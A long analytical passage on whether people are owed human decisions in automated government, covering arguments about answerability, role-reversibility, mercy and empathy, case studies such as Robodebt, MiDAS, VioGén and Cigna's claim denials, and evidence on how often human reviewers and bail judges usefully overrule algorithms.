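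Ruth's case shows what might be lost when software makes the decision. If a caseworker stops her payment, Ruth can ask why. The caseworker says Ruth missed three appointments, and Ruth tells her about the guard. The caseworker then has to change her mind or explain why the guard makes no difference. If the caseworker was careless, she can apologise and her manager can discipline her. If the software stops the payment, the manager who bought it can apologise for buying it, but she never made a decision about Ruth.

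Huq's first reply is that officials often act without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court refuses to hear most appeals without explanation, trial judges reject objections with a single word, and legislatures pass laws whose meaning their own members haven't agreed on. If the state had to give full reasons for everything, he argues, it could not carry out its basic obligations.

This shows that people aren't owed reasons for every official act, but Ruth only needs to show that she is owed them for this one. When the Supreme Court declines a case, the losing party usually still has a lower court's reasons, whereas Ruth has none. American law already treats the loss of some benefits as special, since Goldberg v. Kelly (1970) entitles certain recipients to a hearing before the state ends their benefits.

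Huq's second reply is that software's decisions do have reasons, which come from the choices its designers made in advance. Because these choices are fixed in code, an official can't adjust the reasons afterwards to suit a result she has already reached, as a judge might when writing an opinion.

That is an advantage, but it gives Ruth only half of what Tasioulas wants. Perhaps the designers chose three absences because most people who miss that many have stopped looking for work. That is a reason for the rule, but they settled on it before Ruth objected, so it can't be an answer to what she says about the guard.

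*Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese 2021) defends a similar position with an analogy. An official who fines a food company for keeping perishable food too warm doesn't have to know how a thermometer works, only that it is accurate. Coglianese thinks an agency could likewise justify a learning algorithm by describing its type and objective, and by showing that it does at least as well as the existing process. But a thermometer only measures temperature, and someone else has decided that food at that temperature justifies a fine. Ruth might accept that the software counted her absences correctly and still want to know why she lost the payment because of them.

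A language model could give a claimant an answer, perhaps a good one, but it could not take responsibility for that answer. An official could, by reading the exchange and endorsing or rejecting the model's reasons. The official would need to do this only when a claimant challenged a decision. Answerability is therefore a good argument for human review on request, and a weaker one for having a human make every decision from the start. It also requires a reviewer who can say more than that the system refused the claim.

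### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should be vulnerable to such decisions themselves, which they call role-reversibility. The judge and the judged should be people who could, in a meaningful sense, have changed places, so that the judge looks at the defendant and thinks "there but for the grace of God". Citizens who judge each other on these terms are governing themselves. Software can't take part because it can't go to prison or lose its income, and they say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants.

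Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A court summons members of the public, who decide a case and then return to ordinary life. Jurors could later be defendants themselves, and acquitted defendants could be called for jury service. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this possibility of changing roles explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons to keep it, though they don't claim, at least not in any strong sense, that juries began for this reason.

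A bank is different. A loan officer may need a loan one day, but the applicant will probably never have any say over whether she gets it. More importantly, her authority comes from the bank, not the public. The bank is deciding what to do with its own money, and a disappointed applicant can try another lender. The same goes for a manager who rejects a job application. People can have good complaints about automated lending and hiring, but it would be odd to complain that these are failures of self-government, because the public wasn't governing itself through those decisions.

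Ruth's caseworker is somewhere in between. She exercises public authority, but if she lost her job she might have to claim the same benefit under the same rules. A review in the online law journal Jotwell extends the article's idea to agency directors and commissioners. It argues that anyone who dispenses justice in a democracy must be someone who could also be subject to the laws they apply, and contrasts this with authoritarian systems, which place officials above the people they judge.

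A requirement that decision-makers be subject to the rules they apply is easy to meet, though. The director of a welfare agency is subject to the rules on unemployment benefit because they would apply to her if she ever claimed it, but with a large salary and good savings, she probably never will. If this is enough, nearly any human qualifies, including a caseworker who clears two hundred cases on screen without imagining herself in anyone's place. Requiring a realistic prospect of the same treatment would disqualify many human decision-makers as well as the software.

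Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) raises a different objection in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. He accepts that role-reversibility is necessary while humans judge, but argues that it serves further ends, which a system of AI judges might achieve in another way. One such end could be restraint, since people who may suffer under a rule have a reason not to make it cruel. The officials who set the limit at three absences could have that reason even if software applied the limit.

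Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would probably not accept this, because they value the relationship between judge and judged apart from its effects. Their later article describes that relationship as a reason to keep some human judgment even if machines become better in every utilitarian sense. The two sides disagree about whether a court without a human judge would lack anything if it were just as restrained, fair and accurate. It is easier to believe that something would be missing from a murder trial than from a decision about four weeks of benefit.

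### Mercy

In the later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez give role-reversibility a more definite purpose. They argue that it makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle.

Mercy differs from equity in Aristotle's sense. A caseworker who excuses Ruth for avoiding the guard is still following the purpose of the rules. Suppose instead that Ruth overslept three times. The rule fits her case and she has no excuse, but the caseworker sees that she is sorry and behind with her rent, and lets her off.

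Huq thinks mercy is a poor basis for a right because nobody is entitled to it. He adds that mercy has become rare even in criminal justice, where the case for it is strongest, and he sees no reason why a revival should begin with algorithms.

His first point is less decisive than it looks. A prisoner has no right to a pardon but may have a right to ask for one. In the same way, Ruth could have a right to ask for mercy from someone able to grant it, even if she has no right to receive it. But that person can be merciful only if the law gives them discretion. While Australian law still said that officers "must" cancel a payment, they had no discretion, so the humans who decided job seekers' cases could not show them mercy.

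Whether software could be merciful depends on what mercy involves. A program that waived one penalty in ten at random would be lenient, but hardly anyone would call it merciful. A language model told to go easy on people who are sorry would come closer. But mercy may not have to be personal. Governments sometimes grant amnesties to thousands of people whose names no official has read. If an amnesty is merciful, then perhaps an official who sets the software to forgive everyone's first three absences is merciful too, although she can't take pity on Ruth in advance.

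Pity can lead to unequal treatment. Another claimant who overslept three times might lose her income because she got a sterner caseworker, or because she was just as sorry but worse at showing it. A more lenient rule would help both claimants without requiring either to make a good impression.

### Empathy without the decision

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks automated government could be more accurate, more accountable and even fairer than government is now, but still lack feeling. That lack hardly matters when someone is booking a campsite, but when the government makes a decision that could change someone's life, he wants that person to be able to talk to a human who listens and shows concern.

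According to Coglianese, the main American test of due process, from Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), offers little support for requiring a human decision when it is no more accurate. Courts applying the test weigh the private interest at stake, the chance of reducing errors, and the cost to the government. Software can do well on errors and costs, and the test gives almost no weight to whether anyone listens to the person affected.

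Even so, he opposes a right to a human decision. Human decisions are not always empathetic, and he thinks the public would have to accept all the flaws of human judgment to keep one of its virtues. He cites a 2011 study of the fifteen most active judges in one office that hears American disability claims, in which some judges granted fewer than 10% of their claims and others more than 90%. He suggests that courts instead consider a right to human empathy, asking whether an interest is important enough to require an agency to provide human contact and help alongside its automated process.

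Ruth has already experienced a version of this proposal. The clerk who took her call from the ward may have been very kind, but the software still stopped the payment. Sympathy from someone who can't change a mistaken decision may only make it more frustrating. Coglianese's proposal works better when the decision is correct. If Ruth really has lost her entitlement, someone with no power over the result could still explain this gently and help her find emergency support.

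It also depends on what agencies do with the money they save by automating. Coglianese hopes that automation will free officials to spend more time with the public. According to one study he quotes, American federal employees spend about 2% of their time, less than an hour a week, communicating with customers and others outside their agencies. Agencies could use the savings to increase that time considerably, but they could also keep the money.

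Huq is more skeptical of empathy. Virginia Eubanks argued that without it, bias against women and minorities becomes more likely. Huq replies that giving officials more room for compassion also leaves more room for prejudice, which is harder to correct across thousands of officials than in one piece of software. He cites Britain's National Health Service to show that a state can act compassionately without relying on immediate human contact, but this is an odd example because most NHS patients have been treated by staff in person.

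### What people say they want

These arguments appeal to what it is like to have a machine decide about you. Reuben Binns and colleagues asked people about this in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), which reports three experiments on hypothetical automated decisions, such as loan refusals. Participants worried about arbitrariness, generalising from other people, and indignity. Some felt that "the very idea" of deciding something important from past data was unfair (quoted in Huq).

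The experiments varied the explanation people received but not whether a human or a program had decided. They therefore can't show whether participants would have minded less if a bank clerk had refused the loan using the same data. The style of explanation made a difference mainly when participants saw several styles and could compare them.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia ran two experiments asking Americans to judge the fairness of legal proceedings led by a human or an AI judge. People thought the human-led proceedings were fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and when its decision was easier to interpret. In some circumstances, people rated an AI judge that offered a hearing and a more interpretable decision as no less fair than a human judge who didn't.

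Their most useful finding is that the gap seemed to come more from beliefs that a human would be more accurate and thorough than from doubts about whether the litigant could speak or whether the judge understood her point of view. So many people who say that a human judge is fairer may be predicting better results. That is a problem for anyone who cites public opinion in support of dignity or role-reversibility, because those arguments are meant to hold even when the results are the same. It also means that opinion could change as people gain experience with the technology, and both sets of experiments took place before most people had used a chatbot for anything important.

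To find out whether people value a human judge for reasons other than accuracy, an experimenter would have to tell them how often human and automated judges are wrong, make sure they believed it, and then let them choose. The human judge in the experiment should also resemble the one they would actually get, because most people probably imagine someone attentive and might answer differently about a caseworker with two hundred screens to get through.

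Something like this choice arose in Flint, Michigan, where Huq recounts that in 2018 the city stopped using a highly effective program that predicted which homes had defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, it went back to human decisions, which found far fewer defective pipes. People are evidently willing to give up a lot of accuracy to get a process they prefer. But Flint's residents had good reasons to distrust any official claim about their water, so they may not have believed that the program was more accurate. They may also have objected to how the city used the program rather than to the absence of a human.

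Even a clear preference for human decisions would not establish a right to them. Some patients would prefer a doctor of their own race, but a hospital has no duty to provide one. Conversely, if everyone got used to software that stopped their income without explanation, Tasioulas could still say that somebody owed them an answer. Attitudes are better evidence of harm than of a right. If people feel degraded by a process, that counts against the process, even if a philosopher thinks they shouldn't feel that way.

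The psychologist Tom Tyler and others have argued that people are more willing to obey officials who seem fair and trustworthy, although a 2017 review by Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep challenged the evidence. If Tyler is right, a welfare office has a practical reason to offer a process that claimants accept. But this reason is less secure than a right is supposed to be, because the office could stop offering a human decision once claimants were content without one.

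It also matters who bears the added risk of error. Suppose the office's caseworkers wrongly stop payments in ten of every hundred cases and its software does so in five. If Ruth knows this and still wants a caseworker, she bears most of the extra risk herself, and the office has little reason to refuse apart from the expense. If the law sends every claimant to a caseworker, five more people in every hundred wrongly lose their income, even though they may not want a human decision.

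## Do human reviewers look at the case?

Most arguments for a human decision assume that the human will look at the case. In two of the best-known failures of automated welfare, Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, agencies used software to accuse people of owing money or committing fraud, and in most cases nobody checked first. Other governments and companies have had a person review the software's output before it takes effect, but that person has often approved nearly everything.

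### Accusations nobody checked

Australians on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. From July 2015 the Department of Human Services compared these reports with tax records. According to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, the department divided a person's yearly income by 26 and automatically raised a debt against them if the result didn't match what they had reported.

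Averaging works only for people who earn the same amount all year. Suppose Ruth earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefit for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Robodebt would have spread her wages over the whole year, calculated her income as $1,000 every fortnight, and required her to repay some or all of her benefit. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, whose author wrote an expert report for the royal commission on the scheme, adds that averaging worked particularly badly for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

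The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. An appeals tribunal rejected averaging in numerous individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The tribunal's members evidently looked at the cases, but the department kept using the same method on everyone else until November 2019. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records that in 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

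Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports a total of $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. This isn't quite an error rate, because the department may have overpaid some of them, but averaging couldn't show which ones.

Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* says that the lack of human oversight set Robodebt apart from earlier uses of algorithms. Robodebt is therefore good evidence for wanting human oversight, but an officer ordered to divide annual income by 26 would have raised the same debts. To avoid that, the officer would have needed the payslips and permission to act on them.

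From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) could issue a finding of benefit fraud without any human involvement. Northern Express, a local newspaper, describes the case of Martin, a claimant with a part-time job. Her employer paid her every two weeks, but she had to report her income weekly, so she halved each payment. The employer had reported her actual weekly earnings, the figures didn't match, and the software classified the mismatch as fraud. It took her a year and a half to win her case, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

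According to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database, the state reviewed some of these cases after federal officials, including the Michigan congressman Sander Levin, raised concerns. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93% of those reviewed. The University of Michigan's STPP program (2024) still cites 93% as the system's error rate, although that figure covers only the first batch.

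The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and nobody had appealed. In most of the reversals across the whole review, the claimant had received too much money but had not meant to commit fraud. So MiDAS often detected a real discrepancy but misclassified it as fraud. Wage records don't show whether a person lied or misunderstood a form, and the obvious way to find out is to ask the person.

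In another 22,589 cases, the computer raised the suspicion and then passed the case to an investigator. The agency reversed 44% of those findings. We can't conclude from these figures that the investigators roughly halved the error rate, because the agency doesn't explain how it chose the cases to refer. More importantly, the review covered only people who had received a penalty, so it left out any accusation that an investigator looked at and dropped. The figures therefore don't measure how many mistakes the investigators caught.

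Nearly 10,000 findings were mistaken even though an investigator had been involved. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), suggests a reason. The agency had averaged the person's quarterly wages in 72% of the cases with some staff involvement that had been reversed by then. The investigators may well have relied on the same sort of average that caused Robodebt's errors, in which case involving them didn't provide any better evidence.

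Michigan stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015. Two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million, and the agency's director said restoring public trust had required a painstaking review.

### Signing for the software

A clerk had the final say when Polish job centres, after a reform in 2014, sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. *Poland*, by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, describes how software calculated the profile from 24 pieces of data. Clerks collected many of these in an interview and had to match each answer to a fixed list. The question of what mainly kept a person out of work had 22 permitted answers. About 30% of people were placed in the third profile, for those with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres had little to offer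 them.

The clerk could accept or refuse the computer's choice. According to early statistics, clerks overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases, mostly because they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also because they feared trouble from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

Practice varied a good deal between offices. In many areas the computer effectively decided, while in others clerks used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some clerks adjusted decisions to suit what the unemployed person wanted. A clerk who understood the scoring could also have changed the result by picking a different answer from the list, which the statistics would not have recorded as an override. So clerks may have influenced somewhat more than 1 in 100 decisions.

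The Polish government's evaluation found that 44% of job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work. The Supreme Audit Office concluded that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, rather than the government, should have specified the data the system used. The government then proposed to abolish profiling by December 2019.

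Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate whether a man who has attacked his partner will do it again. An officer interviews the woman, checks other evidence and fills in a questionnaire. The software then rates her risk on a scale from negligible to extreme. Her protection depends on the rating and can range from little more than follow-up calls to 24-hour surveillance. Officers may overrule the software, but officials told the New York Times that officers accept its rating about 95% of the time (investigation also published in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, 2024).

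The 95% figure may be old. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) takes it from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also attributes it to a 2014 study. The system has since changed. Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025) reports that VioGén-2 arrived in October 2024 and that a new police protocol would take effect in July 2025. El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* adds that the new model drops the lowest risk level. Officers may now overrule the software more often or less often than the figure suggests.

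In January 2022 Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and seven weeks later he killed her. A police report noted that she was tired during questioning and wanted to go home. Her neighbours told the New York Times that the police had not interviewed them. The police had also not spoken to administrators at her children's school, who had seen signs of trouble. An officer who carefully checked the rating against the questionnaire might still have found nothing wrong, because the most useful information was probably missing from the questionnaire.

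A second human doesn't always assess the case afresh. In 2016 VioGén rated Stefany González Escarraman's risk as negligible after her husband punched and choked her. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the VioGén score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to measure the risk adequately and protect her.

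Spain's Interior Ministry calls it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has helped to reduce violence against women, and reports that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% to about 15% of cases since 2007. It also objects to judging the system by killings, which are too rare to predict accurately and sometimes happen more than a year after the first assessment. The ministry has a point. The New York Times found that 55 of 98 women who were later killed had a negligible or low rating. A score with no information would have given that rating to about 81 of them, because 83% of active cases have it. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different periods, but it suggests that officers who followed the score were relying on something better than chance.

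At the American health insurer Cigna, doctors rejected claims without opening the patient's file, according to an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Cigna's software, PXDX, checked each test or procedure against a list of the diagnoses for which the company would pay for it. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the software sent the claim to a doctor, who signed the denial as part of a batch. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Internal records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

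One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours' work. A later article carried by PNHP, an American doctors' group, reported that Cigna's target for requests to approve treatment in advance was four minutes, and that some of the company's doctors complained this was too short to do the job well. At that pace, the 121,000 claims would have taken one person about four years of full-time work.

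Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", and rejected the claim that its doctors denied payment without examining the case. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody missed out on care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. When members sued in California, the company called the lawsuit "highly questionable", according to The Hospitalist.

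A denial that takes 1.2 seconds can still be correct. If the list was medically sound, a doctor who opened the file might usually have reached the same result. But Cigna would seldom have found out when a denial was wrong, because it expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

One patient who did appeal was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. The first Cigna doctor had denied the claim without considering anything in his records. A second apparently did consider something in them, but upheld the denial because they showed no earlier deficiency, overlooking that the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after it was done, an independent doctor read his records and found that the test had been medically necessary.

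### Why reviewers approve

Even conscientious reviewers would have struggled to do better in most of these cases. In some parts of Spain, one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers become less willing to question the score as their workload grows. At Cigna, doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared, so a doctor who opened files would have looked slow.

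The system's design can also make it easier to agree than to disagree. If software has already filled in the answer, the reviewer can agree with one click, but disagreeing requires working out a different answer and perhaps defending it if somebody investigates the disagreement, as in Nevada's plan.

Reviewers also have to think about blame. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, told the New York Times that such a system gets the credit when it succeeds, but when it fails people blame a human for not monitoring it properly. The Polish clerks worried about the consequences of overriding the computer. Both fears are reasonable, and the first might make reviewers more careful, but the second comes up more often because a supervisor can see every override, while a mistake that a clerk has approved may never come to light.

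Often the reviewer can't see what the software missed. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims they received for denial lacked even basic patient information, such as race and gender. In southern Spain, a woman called Luz repeatedly got a low rating because she was too frightened and ashamed to tell the police everything, and she knew some of the officers personally. After she worked with a lawyer who specialised in these cases, her rating rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection. She needed someone she could talk to before the software produced a score, and an officer who could override the score afterwards would not have met that need.

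Reviewers may also lose skill. Someone who has approved recommendations for years gets little practice in judging cases herself, so she may no longer notice a bad recommendation. This seems likely, but none of these investigations measured it, and in Spain many officers never had the skill. AlgorithmWatch reported that in 2017 the Civil Guard, one of the country's main police forces, had only 654 officers in its specialist teams for women and children, fewer than one per station. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who advised on VioGén, said it can help a young officer with little experience to recognise danger. But an officer who depends on the software because he lacks experience is also less able to tell when it is wrong.

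*How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish profiling system, argues that earlier research concentrated on mental limitations that make people rely too much on software. It identifies policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology as four other influences on caseworkers' oversight. A course on automation bias might help a clerk who trusts computers too readily, but it won't help one who already understands the danger and has no time to act on it.

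### Trust and stereotypes

Experiments can remove some of these pressures and test whether people defer to a machine because it is a machine. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, gave participants in the Netherlands an imaginary official decision to make, along with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the experiments did not support automation bias in that sense.

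They also looked for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person's group. One experiment found this pattern, with no clear difference between algorithmic and human advice. A later experiment with civil servants didn't find it. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suggested that officials had become more alert to discrimination. The finding on automation bias doesn't rule out that the Polish clerks deferred to the profile, because their two reasons for accepting it, a queue and a supervisor, were absent from the experiment.

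If selective adherence occurs in real offices, human review could make a system less fair. Suppose software wrongly accuses 100 people in each of two groups of fraud. A caseworker finds the accusations against the first group surprising, checks most of them and clears 60 people. The accusations against the second group fit what she already believes, so she clears only 20. Her 80 overrides would look like evidence that she was paying attention, but the software treated the groups equally, and after her review 40 people in the first group and 80 in the second still face a false accusation.

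Language models raise a further problem because they can draft a whole decision, with reasons, where older systems produced only a score. Pasquale mentions that the staff of two American federal judges used generative AI to draft orders that misquoted state law, referred to people who weren't in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants. Either nobody checked these drafts against the file or the check failed. Two incidents don't show how often this happens, but a reviewer has a good chance of catching mistakes like these. A fact that the draft leaves out, such as Ruth's reason for avoiding the guard, is much harder to spot than a name that doesn't belong in the case, because it isn't on the page.

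### What an override rate can show

The Polish clerks' override rate of 1 in 100 proves little by itself, but together with their own explanations it is fairly strong evidence of rubber-stamping.

Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 decisions and override 100 of them, and 80 of those overrides are right. How well they did depends on how many mistakes the software made. They caught 80% of the mistakes if there were 100, but only 16% if there were 500.

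| | Software makes 100 errors | Software makes 500 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors the reviewers correct | 80 | 80 |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 16% |
| Errors the reviewers miss | 20 | 420 |
| Errors the reviewers add | 20 | 20 |
| Errors left after review | 40 | 440 |

A reviewer who reversed 100 cases at random would also have an override rate of 1%. On average, she would correct one of the software's 100 errors, or five if it had made 500, but nearly all her reversals would replace a correct decision with a wrong one. A high override rate is no more reassuring by itself, because reviewers can overrule correct decisions.

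Measuring how many errors reviewers catch requires rechecking the decisions they approved. Michigan did something similar when it re-examined penalties that people hadn't appealed. Without that check, the 22,589 cases that went to an investigator might have looked like evidence that human review worked. But Michigan looked only at people it had accused, so its figures don't show how much real fraud the system missed.

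Errors in VioGén's ratings are hard even to define. Suppose the software rates a woman's risk as high, the police patrol her street, and nobody attacks her. The rating may have been too high, or the patrols may have worked. An officer who lowers a rating from high to medium changes both the prediction and the protection she gets, so what happens next doesn't clearly show whether the prediction was accurate or the protection was adequate.

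### Can a weak safeguard do harm?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that a reviewer who approves everything can leave people worse off than if the software had decided alone. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world that call for human oversight. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned two controversial American risk assessment tools.

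Green found that the policies rarely cite evidence that oversight works. When they do refer to research on how people use algorithms, it is usually to raise doubts, particularly about people relying too much on the algorithms. He concludes from his own review of the evidence that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies call for.

His second criticism follows from the first. An agency with a faulty or controversial tool should have to defend it or stop using it, but a human oversight policy lets the agency answer that a person makes the final decision. That answer gives the public a false sense of security. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the tool can blame the person who signed off on the decision.

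Spain is an example of the first danger. Since 2015, Spanish law has required governing bodies and processes, including auditing, for fully automated systems in public administration. Eticas points out that this requirement doesn't cover systems in which a human takes part. VioGén is exempt because an officer can change its score, even if officers leave it unchanged 95% of the time. Article 22 of the GDPR is stricter because it still applies when human involvement is only token. Eticas offered to audit VioGén confidentially for free, but the audit never took place.

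Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, also argues that companies pass responsibility to reviewers who have little power. He goes too far in adding that an organisation with enough staff to examine every decision and justify it as their own wouldn't need the software. Michigan could have let a computer approve ordinary claims and had staff examine only suspected fraud, which would still have saved a great deal of work. But he is right that careful review reduces the saving that made automation attractive, so organisations always have a reason to do less of it.

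The obvious reply to Green is that his criticisms apply to bad review, and that good review exists. The tribunal members who rejected Robodebt's averaging did their job, as did the independent doctor who read van Terheyden's records. In Michigan, administrative law judges reversed or modified the agency's decision in 41% of all cases in the year to September 2016. The agency explained that hearings often bring out facts it hadn't known. A right to this kind of review is plainly worth having.

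Green accepts part of this, since he doesn't want governments simply to abandon oversight and leave decisions to the software. But the reviewers in these examples had advantages that a clerk with an accept button lacks. They saw only the small share of cases in which people appealed, and each case came from someone who thought the decision was wrong and could point to the mistake. A legislature that requires a human to approve every decision but doesn't pay for that kind of attention can't expect the same results.

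It is also hard to prove afterwards that a review was bad, because a careless approval bears the same signature as a careful one. Pasquale discusses the law professor Adam Samaha's idea of "thoughtfulness audits", which would check whether officials had really considered their cases. Samaha himself has reservations, because rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify, audits cost money, and the people who want them often lack the power to impose them. He also thinks rubber-stamping can sometimes be justified because it produces decent decisions at a tolerable cost. That might be true if the tool is reliable and the penalty is small, but then the agency should defend the tool on its record and not claim that a human considered each case.

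The reply doesn't refute Green's argument about blame either. When Ruth's caseworker wrongly approves the last of her two hundred screens, the manager who set her workload can truthfully say that a human made the decision, and the record will show the caseworker's name.

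## Are decisions better when people overrule the machine?

In one large American bail court, most judges made worse decisions when they overruled the algorithm. Staff on child-protection hotlines seem to have done better. The difference probably depends largely on whether the human had relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

### What an override has to achieve

Suppose the software can recommend only that the office stop a payment or continue it. Overriding a wrong recommendation then corrects an error, and overriding a right one creates an error. A caseworker's overrides therefore reduce the number of errors only if the software was wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides.

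It is hard to improve decisions by overruling software that is already good. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, the caseworker has to find cases in which it is wrong more than half the time, which is more than ten times its usual error rate.

The threshold changes if one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose that wrongly stopping someone's income does four times as much harm as wrongly paying it. The caseworker should then overrule the software and continue a payment whenever she thinks there is more than a one in five chance that the software is wrong. If she continues ten payments and is right about three, she has corrected three errors and added seven. But if each wrong payment counts as one unit of harm, she has prevented twelve units and caused seven. In a study that only counted errors, her overrides would wrongly appear to have made things worse.

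*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes two situations in which a human should be able to override a rule, when the data contain an error and when unusual facts make the rule unreliable. Meehl's professor with the broken leg is an example of the second. In both situations, the human needs information besides the score and has to use it well.

### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is probably the most careful test of overrides. It covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

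The law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. This gives researchers a clear standard for assessing the decisions, but they can observe misconduct only among people the judges released. If a judge detains a man whom the algorithm would have released, nobody can know whether he would have returned for trial. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 98%, based on the most and least favourable assumptions about how the detained defendants would have behaved.

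Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using the way the court assigned cases. The court sent defendants arrested at the same time and place to different judges more or less at random, so the judges saw similar people. Some judges released nearly everybody, and their defendants' behaviour is a good guide to how a whole group would behave if nobody were detained. The researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate misconduct at a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for the defendants below each risk score to estimate how much misconduct there would have been at different release rates if the algorithm had made the decisions.

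They then calculated a figure for each judge:

ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm)

M(judge) is the rate of misconduct among the people the judge released. M(algorithm) is the estimated rate if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. Because the release rates are the same, a judge doesn't look unskilled merely for being lenient. If ΔM is positive, the judge's choices about whom to release led to more misconduct than the algorithm's would have.

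An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, but that estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could easily be half or more than four-fifths. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more certain. It held up when the researchers replaced part of the extrapolation with worst-case assumptions, and Angelova and colleagues report the same main results in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

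A judge who does worse than chance is releasing riskier people than the ones she detains. The weaker judges gave too much weight to poor clues, such as an address in another state, and too little to good ones, such as a warning from court staff that the defendant might harm someone. They also overreacted to cases in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. After hearing one, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable fall in misconduct.

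The researchers also built a model that imitated the judges' decisions using only the facts available to the original algorithm. The weaker judges did worse than their imitation, so they would have made better decisions by applying their own habits consistently and ignoring everything else they knew about the defendant. The stronger judges did better than their imitation, which suggests that they were learning something useful from facts the algorithm didn't have.

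These stronger judges, about a tenth of the total, also beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did and had about as many years of experience, although former police officers were less likely to be among them. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. A judge's performance in the first half of the period predicted performance in the second half fairly well, so the differences were not just luck. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reasonably treats the explanation for the stronger judges' success as only suggestive, because the study included 62 judges.

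Angelova and colleagues had more than three years of data, but their estimates were too imprecise to identify reliably how well each individual judge performed. This makes it hard to limit overrides to the best judges. It also means that a defendant who wants a human decision has no way of knowing whether the judge is good at making them.

Closer public scrutiny doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The effect faded soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

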